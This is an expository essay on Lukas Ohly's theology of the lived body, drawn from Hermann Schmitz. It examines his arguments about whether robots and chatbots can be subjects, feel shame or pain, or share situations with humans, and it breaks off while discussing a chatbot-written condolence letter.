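# Lukas Ohly on the lived body, robots and artificial intelligence

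## What is the lived body, and how did Ohly come to use the idea?

Lukas Ohly is a German Protestant theologian who asks what people encounter in a robot or a chatbot, and whether it resembles meeting a person. He was born in Frankfurt in 1969 and took a master's degree in philosophy before his doctorate in theology. He has been a pastor of the Protestant regional church of Kurhessen-Waldeck since 2000. He has taught systematic theology and philosophy of religion at Goethe University Frankfurt since 2004, and has been an adjunct professor there since 2013. His listed research interests include theology, phenomenology and the thinkers Edmund Husserl, Martin Heidegger, Hannah Arendt and Hermann Schmitz. His two books on machines are *Ethik der Robotik und der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2019) and *Ethik für ChatGPT* (2024).

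Phenomenology is the branch of philosophy that describes how things appear to someone who experiences them, before any theory about their causes. Schmitz (1928–2021) is the least known of the four outside Germany, and he gave the body the largest role. He called his programme the New Phenomenology and complained that philosophers since Plato had forgotten the *Leib*, the body as everybody feels it all day long. English has no single word for *Leib* and paraphrases it as "lived body".

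### Two words for the body

A woman steps off the kerb while reading a message, and a horn sounds right beside her. She feels something in her contract before she sees the car. Her breath stops, and for a moment she is aware only of the jolt and the spot where she is. When the car has passed, she breathes out and feels a loosening spread through her chest and down into her legs.

A doctor with the right instruments could record her pulse, her tensed muscles and her adrenaline. These belong to the physical body (*Körper*), which other people can see, touch and measure, and which she too can inspect in a mirror. The jolt and the loosening belong to the lived body. She notices them without looking at or touching herself, and no instrument helps her notice them better.

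Schmitz would say that the fright belongs to the lived body rather than the mind, because it has a location, somewhere around the chest and stomach, and an extent, since it contracts and then spreads. A thought about traffic has neither. The lived body is therefore spatial, though it has no sharp edge at the skin and can't be measured in centimetres. It also doesn't always match the physical body. People who have lost a leg may still feel it, and a patient under local anaesthetic can't feel the jaw the dentist is looking at.

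### Narrowness, width and being struck

In *Leibhaftig. Eine Theologie des Spürens* (2024), a short theology of feeling built on Schmitz, Klaas Huizing singles out one sentence from 1990 as the key to Schmitz's whole system. In it, Schmitz describes the lived body as "the universal sounding board" of everything that affects a human being. He adds that the lived body also turns what affects people into behaviour of their own, and that people define themselves as persons only in relation to it.

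Schmitz starts with breathing, an observation he took from a poem of Goethe's. Breathing in brings a slight pressure and breathing out brings relief, and he treats this alternation between narrowness and width as the basic pattern of everything people feel in the lived body. Fear, pain and effort are narrowing, while relief and drowsiness are widening. Most states mix the two, and the mixture makes them feel alive. In a violent fright, the narrowing separates from the widening and the person freezes. As someone falls asleep, the width dissipates and awareness goes with it. The woman on the kerb goes through most of this range in about two seconds.

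Narrowing alone does not explain why the horn matters to her. Schmitz explains this with the term affective involvement (*affektives Betroffensein*), which means being struck by something in such a way that it concerns oneself and one could not hand it to anyone else. The involvement is passive in that the woman did not choose to take fright, but Schmitz insists that it also has an active side. If she merely registered the horn, as one registers that a shop has closed, the event would remain neutral. It becomes hers because she goes along with it and gets entangled in it before she could have chosen to. Deliberation, he writes, comes too late to prevent this. He calls this combination of passive and active "spontaneous reception".

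Schmitz accepts that something can be a person's own contribution even if that person had no say in it. In critical moments, when there is no time to weigh anything, people either give way or hold firm, and he thinks that even these reactions are open to moral judgement. Huizing is a little uneasy here, since Schmitz grants overpowering feelings so much authority that "I was possessed" could become an excuse. Huizing's remedy is for people to train beforehand the disposition with which they will meet the next shock. Schmitz also leaves room for distance. Adults step back from what strikes them, examine it, and reject it if need be, and then the next fright throws them back into the narrow here and now. He calls these two movements personal emancipation and personal regression. He holds that a person who could no longer regress would also lose the capacity for personal commitment, so on his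 view reflection depends on the involvement from which it withdraws.

### Facts in one's own name

The most philosophically important part of the theory is its distinction between objective and subjective facts. Schmitz calls a fact objective if anyone with enough knowledge and command of the language can state it. For example, it is an objective fact that a woman with a certain name took fright at a crossing at ten past eight. A fact is subjective if at most one person can state it in their own name, although others may talk about it. According to Schmitz, when the woman says "I am frightened", she states more than the objective fact. A list of every objective fact about her, including her fright, would still leave out the fact that she is the one it has happened to. She can know this without first discovering a frightened person and then identifying that person as herself.

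Many philosophers of language would object that the two sentences report a single fact, and that "I" picks out the woman from where she stands, as "here" picks out a place. Nobody concludes from the word "here" that there are local facts which only those present can state. Schmitz's argument requires the sentences to state different facts. His evidence is affective involvement, since the neutral sentence can leave her unmoved even when she knows that it is true of her, while the sentence with "I" cannot. This may not be enough, because a defender of the single fact can reply that two ways of grasping it may differ in how much they move people. The dispute matters for any argument about machines that uses the idea. If subjective facts are real, a being without affective involvement lacks a whole class of facts. If they are only a feature of the first person, there is no such class for it to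 lack, though the missing involvement may still be serious.

### Feelings that fill a room

In *Der Gefühlsraum* (1969), a part of his *System der Philosophie*, Schmitz set out his best-known thesis, that feelings are atmospheres spread out in space rather than private states inside people. These atmospheres can seize anyone who comes within their reach. Being seized happens in the individual's lived body, as narrowing or widening.

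A familiar kind of case supports Schmitz's view. A man in high spirits walks into a room where a family is in mourning. He senses the grief at once and feels it clash with his own mood, so he can hardly be projecting that mood onto the room. He may fall silent without becoming sad. Perceiving a feeling is therefore different from having it oneself, and the usual picture of feelings as inner contents has some trouble with this difference. The opposing explanation is that the man has quickly read the faces, postures and drawn curtains, and inferred how the family feels. Schmitz would say that this describes how the grief reaches the man but leaves out what he encounters. An opponent will answer that there is nothing else to encounter, and I doubt that the example alone can settle the disagreement.

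Schmitz's followers disagree about whether anyone can produce atmospheres on purpose. Huizing reports that the philosopher Gernot Böhme thought people could, while Schmitz himself was very reserved about the idea. Huizing leans towards Böhme, noting that lighting technicians, stage designers and spin doctors do it for a living, often successfully. If Huizing and Böhme are right, a powerful atmosphere in a room doesn't prove that whatever produced it feels anything.

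### Church buildings, clones and an all-knowing God

Schmitz's ideas have a clear appeal for theologians, since he defined religion as "behaviour out of being affected by something divine" and, in describing the divine, followed the theologian Rudolf Otto, who held that the holy both terrifies and fascinates. Even so, Protestant theologians were slow to take up Schmitz's work. According to Huizing, Manfred Josuttis did so first, in practical theology, the discipline concerned with worship and pastoral work, and the systematic theologian Hermann Timm and his students followed in the late 1990s.

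Ohly followed soon afterwards with *Trinität und Kirchenraum* (2005), an article in the journal *Praktische Theologie* subtitled "an attempt following Hermann Schmitz". It is about how the Trinity, the Christian doctrine that God is one and yet Father, Son and Holy Spirit, bears on the space inside a church. If feelings are atmospheres, as Schmitz holds, a church can be a place where something seizes people bodily, and its architecture does more than illustrate beliefs they already hold. But Schmitz offers no doctrine of a personal God, and what he keeps of Christianity after removing the metaphysics is, at its core, love as allegiance to a heroic Jesus. A theologian therefore has to go beyond Schmitz to connect a felt atmosphere with the Trinity.

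Ohly supplies it most clearly in a later work, *Gottesphänomene* ("Phenomena of God"; Ohly 2024). He begins with a difficulty in the Bible. Biblical writers identify God, Christ and the Spirit with one another, yet describe them differently. If all three were objects, this would be a contradiction, because things with different properties cannot be identical. Ohly avoids the contradiction by denying that God is an object. He takes the three names to stand for three categories in which people have to speak of God, and behind them he finds three phenomena that belong together: that things are what they are, that this befalls people, and that it remains present. The last is the closest to the question of the church building, and had already given him the title of an earlier book on the Holy Spirit, *Anwesenheit und Anerkennung* ("Presence and Recognition", 2015).

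Between his work on the church building and this late system, Ohly (2008) wrote a book on bioethics, *Der gentechnische Mensch von morgen und die Skrupel von heute* ("The Genetically Engineered Human of Tomorrow and the Scruples of Today"). It was his Habilitation, the second thesis that German universities traditionally expect of future professors. The book considers germline therapy, which alters genes that a patient's descendants will inherit, and reproductive cloning, which would produce a child with the genome of someone who already exists. According to its subtitle, it studies how the human lived body is constituted, and how someone becomes a self, in the "principled" objections to both techniques, meaning objections that would stand even if the procedures were perfectly safe.

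Schmitz's distinction helps explain why the lived body should matter to genetics, though this is a reconstruction and Ohly's own reasoning may differ. A genome belongs to the physical body, and laboratories can read, copy and edit it from outside. A clone would share the donor's genome, much as identical twins share one, but not the donor's subjective facts. When the clone is frightened, the donor cannot state that fright in the first person. On these premises, the popular objection that cloning duplicates a person fails. Another worry remains, that the clone would have to become a self in a body that others have planned. The title of a 2005 essay by Ohly on therapeutic cloning, "Das Erschrecken vor sich selbst" (taking fright at oneself), at least sounds closer to this worry than to the objection about duplication.

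In his boldest early piece, *Eine leibphänomenologische Herleitung der Allwissenheit Gottes*, Ohly (2009) set out to derive God's omniscience from the phenomenology of the lived body. Theologians usually derive it from the concept of a perfect being, who could not lack any knowledge. Librarians have catalogued the article under "restriction", experience of the self, omniscience and the knowability of God. "Restriction" is very probably what Schmitz calls narrowness.

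In Schmitz's terms, such a derivation might run as follows, though the steps are again a reconstruction and should not be attributed to Ohly. A mind that knew every objective fact would know that a certain woman took fright at a certain crossing, but if Schmitz is right, it would still miss what she states by saying "I am frightened". A God who knows everything cannot miss that, and so cannot know her only as a spectator does. For the woman, the fright singles her out before she has described or even recognised herself, and she cannot stand aside from it. A believer may understand this as being known, more closely than she knows herself. Omniscience would then mean that nobody's involvement is closed to God, which is different from having a complete list of truths. The believer's step is the weak point, because the fact that something singles the woman out does not show that someone knows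 her, and phenomenology alone will not show this either.

Ohly thus knew the vocabulary of the lived body from doctrine and medical ethics well before he turned to machines. His teaching reflected this turn in summer 2014, when he gave a seminar on living with robots and being controlled by them, and again in 2019, the year of the robot book, when he gave one called "Persons, Animals, Computers", on the moral status of intelligent beings.

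### One source among four

Not everything Ohly writes applies Schmitz's philosophy. In *Gottesphänomene*, his most systematic philosophical work, Ohly confines himself to Husserl, Heidegger and Arendt, with an excursion to the theologian Rudolf Bultmann, and the index of names has no entry for Schmitz. The idea of the lived body there comes from Husserl. In Husserl's account of empathy, I perceive a physical body, notice that it resembles mine, and so take it for the lived body of another subject. A well-made humanoid robot is an awkward case for this account, since engineers can produce that resemblance. Ohly gives one section the heading "Meine Leiblichkeit vom Anderen aus", roughly "my lived bodiliness, starting from the other", which suggests that he moves in the opposite direction, from the other to my own lived body.

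The book's central concept is *Tatsächlichkeit* (factuality), which has no counterpart in Schmitz. In the statement that a horse is bigger than a cat, the words "is bigger" specify which fact is meant, but not what makes it a fact. Ohly argues that no further description of the same kind could specify this, and that factuality therefore belongs to a different category from facts. Nor can factuality rest on any condition, because the condition would itself have to be what it is. Everybody relies on factuality without having decided to. Ohly is prepared to call this groundless ground "God", as a cipher and without claiming that God exists beyond such phenomena. A sceptic could object that "it is what it is" is an empty tautology and needs no ground, and Ohly himself asks in his closing chapter whether factuality is anything more than a tautology.

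Ohly does come close to Schmitz in describing how factuality comes to light. It befalls people (his word is *Widerfahren*) and surprises them, and even a complete causal explanation does not resolve their surprise. In the example of the woman at the crossing, a full physiological account of fright would likewise be no substitute for her being frightened. Schmitz concludes from this that some facts exist only for the person they affect. Ohly instead says that factuality is not a subjective phenomenon, since even the "I think" depends on it. He also says that religious feelings are not the focus of his book.

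Ohly mentions machines once in its introduction, in passing. He imagines snow falling on a street lamp outside his house, and remarks that he can also think of this scene without picturing it. He then has only the content, much as a weather sensor registers the snow on the lamp without having a mental image of it.

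## Can a robot feel or be affected?

Ohly approaches this question by looking at what happens to people when they face a robot. According to the publisher's description of his *Ethik der Robotik und der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2019), essential phenomena of encounters between subjects, who experience things from their own point of view, do not occur with robots. For example, people cannot be "lastingly ashamed" in front of robots (*nicht anhaltend schämen*), and they cannot attribute a robot's capacity to learn to any being that does the learning. According to the description, these are theological criteria for the status of the human being, and nobody can replicate them in a machine.

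Shame is a natural choice for a phenomenologist. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Jean-Paul Sartre imagines a man peeping through a keyhole who hears footsteps in the corridor. The man had been completely absorbed in the scene behind the door, but now he is ashamed and experiences himself as someone another person sees. Sartre argues that this shame is already an awareness of the other person, so the man doesn't infer another mind from the footsteps. Ohly published two essays on Sartre in 2005 and 2006, one on encounters with the dead and one on the reality of other people and of God, so he very probably had this discussion in mind.

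With the connecting steps filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. When one subject meets another, certain things can happen. A person can stay ashamed before the other, and can recognise the other as a being that learns.
2. These phenomena are essential to such meetings, so where they cannot occur, nobody is meeting a subject.
3. People who know that they are facing a robot cannot stay ashamed before it, and they find no being there to whom its learning belongs.
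4. So people do not meet robots as subjects.
5. Whatever people cannot meet as a subject is not a subject.
6. So robots are not subjects.

The publisher's description covers the first four steps, except for the words "who know that they are facing a robot". That qualification is a necessary addition, because a patient who mistook a very good android for a nurse would stay ashamed for as long as the mistake lasted. The fifth step is a reconstruction, but Ohly needs it, or something like it, to draw a conclusion about the robot from the encounter.

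### A patient undresses

The following illustration does not come from Ohly. A man is recovering from a hip operation, and a care robot with two camera eyes is helping him wash. It asks him in a pleasant voice to take off his gown. He undoes the ties, notices the robot's head turning towards him, and feels his face grow hot. He turns to the wall. Then he remembers that this is a machine and that nobody is watching. He lets the gown drop, a little annoyed with himself, and soon he is mostly thinking about how cold the room is.

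Ohly can accept that the man blushes and that his embarrassment is real affective involvement, even though a motor in the robot's plastic neck set it off. Ohly's argument requires only that the shame should fade once the man remembers that he is facing a robot. Shame requires somebody to be ashamed in front of, and when the man looks for that person, he finds no one.

If a nurse took the robot's place, the patient could also try to calm himself by thinking that she has seen thousands of others and has her mind on her break. This might help, and after a week he might feel no shame. But she would still be somebody who could look up at him. So Ohly should predict only that shame before people can last, not that it always does.

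If the man then learns that the cameras send pictures to the ward office, his shame may come back and stay. Ohly could reply that the man is now ashamed before the staff, and that the robot itself still does not see him. A similar answer works if the man is ashamed of his ageing body whether or not anyone is in the room.

Sartre's continuation of the story is harder to deal with. The man at the keyhole looks round and finds that the footsteps were a false alarm, but his shame does not simply end there. He may give up spying, or he may carry on with a pounding heart, alert to every creak, because he now feels exposed to other people in general. If shame can outlast the discovery that nobody is there, it can presumably outlast the discovery that only a robot is there. Ohly would have to say that the lingering shame is directed at absent people. That is plausible, but the question then depends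 on whom someone is ashamed before, and no longer on how long the shame lasts.

The example has a more serious problem. The patient stops being ashamed because he believes the robot is not a subject. If the hospital had persuaded him that this model was conscious, he might well have stayed facing the wall. His calm is evidence of what he believes about robots, and that belief could be wrong.

### From how robots appear to what they are

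The claim that people do not experience robots as subjects is about people, and it could be true even if some robots were subjects. Alexis de Tocqueville, relying on Voltaire's secretary, tells of the physicist Émilie du Châtelet, who undressed in front of her servants because she did not think it well proven that valets were men. Her servants were subjects even though she felt no shame in front of them.

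In *Can and Should Language Models Act Politically?* (2024), which applies Hannah Arendt's theory of action to chatbots, Ohly answers a similar objection, that slave owners treated human beings as speaking tools. He replies that they could do so only by ignoring that these people already belonged to the plurality of human beings. On this view, du Châtelet could have been ashamed before her valets but had somehow unlearned it. The example does not refute Ohly, since he holds that lasting shame before a robot is impossible, not merely rare. But an impossibility is much harder to support, because even a thousand calm patients would not show that nobody could ever stay ashamed before any robot.

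One way to close the gap is to rethink what a subject is. In the same article, Ohly argues that a person's individuality is not one of her properties. He follows Arendt's observation that when we try to say who somebody is, we end up saying what she is by listing qualities she shares with others. Individuality, he writes, "happens to her and to us". If so, there is no hidden property of being somebody that a robot might have without anyone noticing. Appearing as a subject would then be much closer to being one.

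This account can't be complete, though. A patient whom doctors wrongly believe to be unconscious is a subject before any of them notices. Ohly also writes that a child distinguishes itself from others from the beginning, and that the people around it perceive this and have to recognise it. So there is something for them to perceive, and one can still ask whether a robot has it.

Ohly's other argument does not depend on how machines appear. He argues that nobody could become an individual through adaptation alone, because a blank slate that only took on the marks of its surroundings would remain trapped in them. A child is already an individual when it adapts, whereas a chatbot acquires an individual profile only as a result of its use. The same model also develops different profiles with different users at the same time, and none of them is identical with the model. Ohly presents it as a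 point of logic that personal individuality cannot be the effect of a causal process.

This later argument helps explain the remark about learning in the description of the robot book. It is clear who has learned when a child learns to ride a bicycle, but it is hard to say which robots have learned anything when a manufacturer copies one robot's improved grip to ten thousand others overnight.

A robot with a single body and a memory that nobody copies would be a better candidate for a being that learns. Ohly's only remaining objection to such a robot is his general claim about causes, but embryos also develop through causal processes. In the human case, he answers this by holding that two different categories can apply to one situation. For example, people need sound waves to speak but pay no attention to them while speaking. If a causal description and individuality can both be true of a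 human speaker, however, a causal description of a machine does not by itself rule out individuality either. Ohly needs a further reason why the two can go together in humans but never in machines.

If people did stay ashamed before a machine although they knew what it was, Ohly could say that they were really ashamed before its engineers or an imagined public. If that did not fit, he could call their shame a mistake. But then he would have to explain why the absence of shame is evidence that a machine is not a subject, if the presence of shame is no evidence that it is one. He seems inclined to discount such appearances, since he says that the profiles of language models that interact with one another are individuals only from a human perspective. His remaining option would be to admit that these people had met a subject, and then it would be false that nobody can replicate the criteria.

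Such a machine may not be far-fetched, given how people already deal with technology. In *Digitaler Animismus*, the theologian Moos observes that people ascribe the qualities of subjects to digital devices, both in daily life and in theory, and he studies the practices by which they treat something as a subject or stop doing so. In *Robotik und die Zuschreibung von Bewusstsein*, Heil, Wadephul and Wendland (2019) describe how Angela Merkel exchanged pleasantries and discussed football results on stage in 2018 with Sophia, a humanoid robot from Hanson Robotics. Heil and colleagues consider the staging a success, but being polite to a robot in front of an audience is very different from feeling ashamed before it in private.

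### Is the right organisation enough?

Functionalists would reject Ohly's approach. They define a mental state by its causes and effects. Pain, for example, is the state that injury tends to cause and that leads to wincing, avoidance and worry. The material does not matter, just as a chess king can be made of wood or ivory. Whether the care robot feels anything would depend on how its parts work together, and the patient's blushes would not be evidence either way.

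The philosopher Thomas Metzinger's theory of self-consciousness fits this view. In *Die Selbstmodell-Theorie der Subjektivität*, he asks what is minimally sufficient for a conscious self to arise, and looks for the answer in the brain's representational and functional properties. His central concept is the phenomenal self-model, roughly the brain's running picture of the whole organism. Because the organism does not recognise this picture as a picture, it experiences itself as somebody. Metzinger (2013) concludes that the felt sense of "I" and the changing contents of self-consciousness exist, but that subjects are not among the irreducible constituents of reality. In *Empirische Perspektiven aus Sicht der Selbstmodell-Theorie der Subjektivität*, Metzinger (2013) discusses how self-consciousness could arise in a physical information-processing system "such as the human brain", a wording that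 does not restrict it to brains.

Ohly had already criticised Metzinger's theory in *Die Wiederkehr des Homunkulus* (2011). A homunculus is a little man inside the head who watches what the senses deliver. Philosophers mock the idea because the little man would need another one inside his own head. According to Ohly, materialists call subjectivity itself a homunculus because they regard it as an illusion constructed by the brain. He objects that Metzinger does not make clear what this illusory "I" is supposed to be, and that Metzinger's theory of representation does not justify calling it an illusion. Ohly even argues that one could use the theory to make sense of the resurrection of the subject.

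The following details are a reconstruction. An illusion normally deceives someone who exists, such as a traveller who sees water on a hot road. If the "I" is an illusion, there still seems to be someone to whom it appears, and so the little man returns. Metzinger can answer that no one is deceived and there is only a system with an inaccurate model of itself. Ohly could then reply that a toothache hurts whether or not the model is accurate. As for resurrection, if the self is the content of a representation, it need not depend on one particular piece of tissue, and God could let something else carry it after death.

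If God can give a self a new carrier, a critic of robots needs to explain why an engineer could not. Ohly is reasoning from Metzinger's premises here and doesn't have to share them. But even if his whole critique is right, he has defended the reality of the subject only against people who explain it away. A functionalist can agree that subjects are real and add that a suitably organised robot would be one.

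Schmitz's subjective facts would give Ohly a stronger reply, since no description of how a system works would include them. But a full description of a brain also leaves them out, and people with brains do feel. If such descriptions do omit subjective facts, they omit them for nerve cells as much as for circuits, so the omission alone cannot show that only circuits lack a subject.

### Pain in a soft machine

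Pain is a harder case for Ohly than shame, because someone can be in pain while alone. Misselhorn devotes a chapter of *Künstliche Intelligenz und Empathie* to whether robots can feel pain, and connects the question with new trends in biorobotics, the building of robots modelled on living things. She also wrote a chapter on the possibilities and limits of artificial empathy for *Die Philosophie der Bio-Robotik* (2024), a collection covering both soft and hard machines.

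Tamborini (2024) describes an early hard robot in *Die Philosophie der Bio-Robotik*. At the 1939 New York World's Fair, Westinghouse showed Elektro, a steel robot with a vocabulary of about 700 words and, according to its introduction, a very fine brain of 48 electrical relays. Its operator put a cigarette in its mouth, and Elektro smoked it by drawing air in and blowing it out. Schmitz uses breathing as the model for everything people feel in the lived body, but hardly anyone would suppose that Elektro felt anything as it smoked.

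Pain is harder to rule out in a soft machine. Suppose engineers build a robot that has sensors in a skin that can tear and must keep its energy store full to keep working. It pulls its arm away from a hotplate, protects the arm afterwards and avoids the hotplate in future. Schmitz describes pain as a blocked urge to get away, since nobody can run from their own body. The robot has a mechanical counterpart to this if someone clamps its arm down and the motors strain against the clamp. Misselhorn's question then becomes an objection to Ohly, because a body like this may have whatever pain requires.

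A defender of Ohly can say that all of this concerns the physical body. An observer can record straining motors from outside, just as a doctor could record the pulse of the frightened woman at the crossing. This is correct, and it shows that the robot's behaviour does not prove pain, but it gives no reason to think that pain is absent.

The argument about shame doesn't settle whether a robot can feel, either. Most people undress in front of a cat without shame, though Jacques Derrida gave a famous lecture about feeling ashamed before his. Nobody concludes from this that cats feel no pain. A cat would meet Ohly's criterion of learning, because the cat itself learns, but for most people it would not meet the criterion of shame. The publisher's description presents both as criteria for the status of the *human being*. On a literal reading, a robot before which nobody could stay ashamed might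 still be in pain.

### Testing the lived body with robots

In his University of Düsseldorf dissertation, *Der Leib zwischen Philosophie und Technik*, Voermann (2025) goes further and uses robotics to examine the phenomenology of the lived body. He works with the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty rather than Schmitz, and asks which of Merleau-Ponty's concepts engineers already use and which they could realise. He also draws on artificial neural networks and Matthias Haun's "interoperative robotics", which centres on the interaction between a robot and its surroundings. His topics include habit and phantom limbs. For instance, if a robot's controller kept planning movements for a gripper it no longer had, engineers would have reproduced at least part of the phantom limb phenomenon.

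Voermann does not claim that such a robot would feel anything. Searching for felt qualities in a robot seems fruitless to him because we cannot conclusively establish them in another human being either, so he leaves them out of his models. He says that we recognise someone's sadness from behaviour that we associate with sadness, and he proposes to infer a model's experiential contents in a similar way, without equating experience with behaviour. His reasoning creates a difficulty for Ohly, because anyone who demands proof of feeling from the care robot should explain why the nurse does not have to provide it.

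A phenomenologist will answer that the patient never infers from the nurse's behaviour that she is a subject, because her glance affects him before he has interpreted anything. This describes well how people meet, but the patient blushed just as immediately when the robot turned its head. If that immediate reaction is what counts, the robot briefly passes as a subject too. The patient corrects himself afterwards, but a test based on that correction relies on what he knows about robots.

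Ohly could draw a better reply from Voermann's method. To model a human being with robots, Voermann has to assume that perception, memory and thought are forms of information processing. He also considers it an advantage that a modeller can build the body as a robot and the mind as an artificial intelligence, study each separately and join them later. He notes that this separation is impossible with human beings, but phenomenologists mean something close to this inseparability when they speak of the lived body. The woman's fright at the crossing did not begin in her mind and then travel to her chest. A modeller who joins an unfeeling body to a mind without a location may reproduce everything she does without reproducing her fright.

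Voermann concedes that there is always a gap between a model and reality, and he calls models more or less adequate rather than right or wrong. A successful model would therefore not refute Ohly, but it would weaken the impression that engineers could not even begin to work on the lived body.

### Does feeling require life?

In his chapter on Sophia in the volume edited by Tamborini, the psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs asks whether people can communicate with such robots, whether they can ascribe a quasi-personal status to them, and what it means for people's understanding of themselves if they stop distinguishing simulated encounters from real ones. In his work more generally, Fuchs ties consciousness to life. An organism has to keep itself alive, and it feels this need through states such as hunger, thirst and tiredness. Sophia has no such needs. The conversation with Merkel did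 not tire it, and it loses nothing that matters to it when someone switches it off.

Fuchs's view could supply the step missing from Ohly's argument. Robots would not be subjects because they are not alive, and the patient's shame would fade because he had correctly understood what he was dealing with. But the shame would then be only a sign of the difference between robots and subjects, and the argument would depend on the claim that only living things can feel.

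A functionalist will reject that claim, and the soft robot with its energy store gives some reason to doubt it. Fuchs can reply that recharging a battery is very different from living, since an organism continually builds and renews the body it is trying to preserve. This does distinguish a cell from any care robot on a hospital ward, but it is less clear that engineers could never build something that renews itself in this way.

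## Can a person and a machine share a situation?

A patient can walk down a corridor beside a care robot, take a cup from it and wait for it to move aside without having decided whether it feels anything. An observer can use Schmitz's concepts of situation and encorporation to describe these interactions before deciding what the robot is.

### What holds a situation together

One of Schmitz's standard examples is a driver who avoids an accident on a wet, crowded road. She sees at a glance that the car ahead has swerved, that a lorry is close behind her, that she may crash, and that the gap on the left is her way out. She has no time to consider these things one by one, and afterwards she could not list everything she reacted to.

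Schmitz calls such a whole a situation. It hangs together, stands out from its surroundings and has meaning. For Schmitz, this meaning consists of states of affairs (that something is so), programmes (what someone should do or wants) and problems (what is still in doubt). These meanings are not all distinct from one another. Schmitz calls this "internal diffuseness", and it is why the driver can grasp so much at once.

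A situation in Schmitz's sense can be a near-accident that is over in seconds, or a friendship or language that may last a lifetime. A situation is shared when several people find themselves in the same whole and are guided by it. Two old friends at dinner know which subjects to avoid and when a joke has gone far enough, though neither has ever spelled this out. People grow so deeply into some shared situations, such as a family or a mother tongue, that they can hardly leave without being harmed. They are usually less deeply attached to others, such as a sports club.

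In *Situationen und Konstellationen* (2005), Schmitz contrasts situations with constellations, which are networks of single items that somebody has already picked out and connected. A railway timetable is a constellation. Schmitz objected to the belief that the whole world is built like one.

This contrast suggests an argument about machines, though the argument is a reconstruction and not Ohly's own. A care robot works with separate items, such as the patient's distance and walking speed, so it has a constellation. The patient has a situation, because he is trying to get back to bed before his legs give out.

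The argument works well for a machine that follows a list of rules. It is weaker for a large language model, which stores what it has learned across billions of numbers rather than as separate entries. Even the developers can't separate this learning into single facts, which sounds rather like internal diffuseness. A follower of Schmitz can reply that a problem is always a problem for someone, and that the driver grasps the danger as her own while no number in the model is in danger. This is a good reply, but it makes sharing a situation depend on affective involvement, so it presupposes an answer to whether a machine can be affected.

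### A ball and a glance

Encorporation (*Einleibung*) is Schmitz's term for when the lived body links up with something or someone else. The interplay of narrowing and widening, which a person can feel on their own when breathing, then extends over both partners.

Suppose a ball flies towards a woman's head and she ducks. She can't see her own head, and she doesn't work out the distance between it and the ball. She feels the ball's approach as a narrowing and moves in response. Schmitz calls this encorporation one-sided because the ball determines her movement throughout and doesn't respond to her. Something similar happens to spectators who hold their breath while an acrobat sways on a rope.

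When two people's eyes meet, each feels the other's look and can hold it, give way or win back the initiative. *New Phenomenology as Perspective for HRI* (2022), a short paper on human-robot interaction by the sociologist Johannes Burow, quotes Schmitz's comparison: the partners "pass dominance to each other like a ball". Burow's own examples include flirting and two pedestrians making way for each other on a busy pavement. For Schmitz, people's certainty that they are dealing with another conscious being also comes from this mutual encorporation, rather than from an inference about the other's behaviour. Schmitz calls both mutual and one-sided encorporation antagonistic, because the partners pull against each other. In solidary encorporation, people such as rowers or singers join in a common rhythm without competing for the lead.

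Schmitz explains how a lived body can link up with a ball, which has none, by pointing to qualities that people both feel in themselves and perceive in things. The most important are suggestions of movement. A march has a forward thrust that listeners feel in their legs, and a falling stone has a downward rush before it hits anything. Robots have many such suggestions of movement. If the care robot swings its arm towards the patient, he leans back, and if it lowers its voice, he may relax a little. His responses are thoroughly bodily, but he would lean back in the same way from a swinging piece of scaffolding, so they are not evidence that the robot has a lived body.

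### Burow's care robots

Burow asks how sociologists can study interaction between people and care robots. Most classic sociological theories assume that interaction takes place between subjects. Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann treat interaction as the experience of other persons, and Erving Goffman assumes that two subjects physically meet. Bruno Latour's actor-network theory includes non-human actors, but Burow finds it more concerned with networks than with interaction. He turns to Schmitz because Schmitz holds that bodily perception comes before conscious perception. A sociologist can therefore describe what happens to a patient bodily without deciding whether the robot is a subject or an object.

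Burow supports the proposal with other researchers' studies and reports no observations of his own. Sherry Turkle describes children growing up with toys that display affection and demand care in return. Other researchers found that children tend to copy what their smart toys express and do, and some describe such toys as hybrids of the animate and the inanimate. Burow also reports that people prefer robots to human carers for some intimate care, although the same literature describes robots as unsuitable for social tasks. This preference fits Ohly's claim that people cannot stay ashamed in front of a robot.

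These studies make it plausible that people respond to robots in ways they do not respond to a wardrobe. But none of them tested encorporation, and Burow himself complains that most research on PARO, a robotic seal used in therapy since 2003, focuses more on researchers and technical functions than on the people in care.

He concludes that one-sided encorporation "obviously occurs with robots". He thinks the crucial question is whether mutual encorporation can occur, and under what conditions, but he leaves it open. To investigate it, he proposes interviews and diaries during or just after an interaction, and artistic methods through which people could show what they felt.

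These methods probably cannot answer the question. The patient and the robot might meet in the corridor and both move to the same side. Both stop, the robot backs up a little, and the patient goes past. In an interview, he says that it felt just like getting out of another person's way. The researcher has learned something real about the patient, but she cannot interview the robot as she could another pedestrian. If mutual encorporation requires narrowing and widening on both sides, as Schmitz's description of the glance suggests, the patient's interview or diary covers only his side.

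Burow's account of how the interaction unfolds is compatible with Ohly's account of whom, if anyone, the patient has met, as long as the encorporation is one-sided. The patient can flinch from the arm, as Burow expects, and still find nobody there, as Ohly expects.

The mutual kind connects the two questions. If robots offered it, people would have the very experience by which, according to Schmitz, they know that another conscious being is present. Ohly would then have to give up his denial or treat the experience as a mistake, as he could with the patient's blush. Burow would also have to address the robot's status, since he would need to say whether a one-way exchange that only feels mutual counts as mutual.

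### A letter of condolence

Ohly discusses chatbots, which have no arms or eyes, in "Als was Texte erscheinen" ("As What Texts Appear"), his chapter in *KI:Text* (2024), which he edited with Gerhard Schreiber. Judging by the book's index, the chapter starts with text generators as tools, including a discussion of tax policy, then turns to trust, and then to how texts appear, deception and the criteria of science. He explains what readers encounter in generated texts in a later chapter on ChatGPT and the "death of the author", in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), edited by Holischka, Kreisbeck and colleagues. The steps below follow the later chapter, but the example is not Ohly's.

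A widow receives a letter and does not yet know that a chatbot composed it. The sender remembers how her husband once repaired a neighbour's bicycle in the pouring rain, and writes, "I miss him."

She reads the letter as being about her husband and as claiming something about him. Ohly argues that she does not choose to read it this way. If readers started by treating a text as empty, they could never discover that it contained anything. If they only put their own claims into it, they would know what it contained before reading it. So he concludes that the text's claim to validity (*Geltung*) must befall them, which he again calls *Widerfahren*. They could escape it only by treating the letters on the page as decoration. Even someone who cannot crack a coded message suspects that it means something. But readers still have to work out exactly what a text claims and whether the claim is true.

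The widow also assumes that someone answers for what the letter says. Ohly says that a human writer raises a validity claim, in which he demands that his readers recognise what he has written and settle with him whether it is valid. Ohly differs here from Jürgen Habermas, who holds that speakers must justify their claims with reasons. Ohly thinks readers share the responsibility, because anyone who rejects a claim also makes one.

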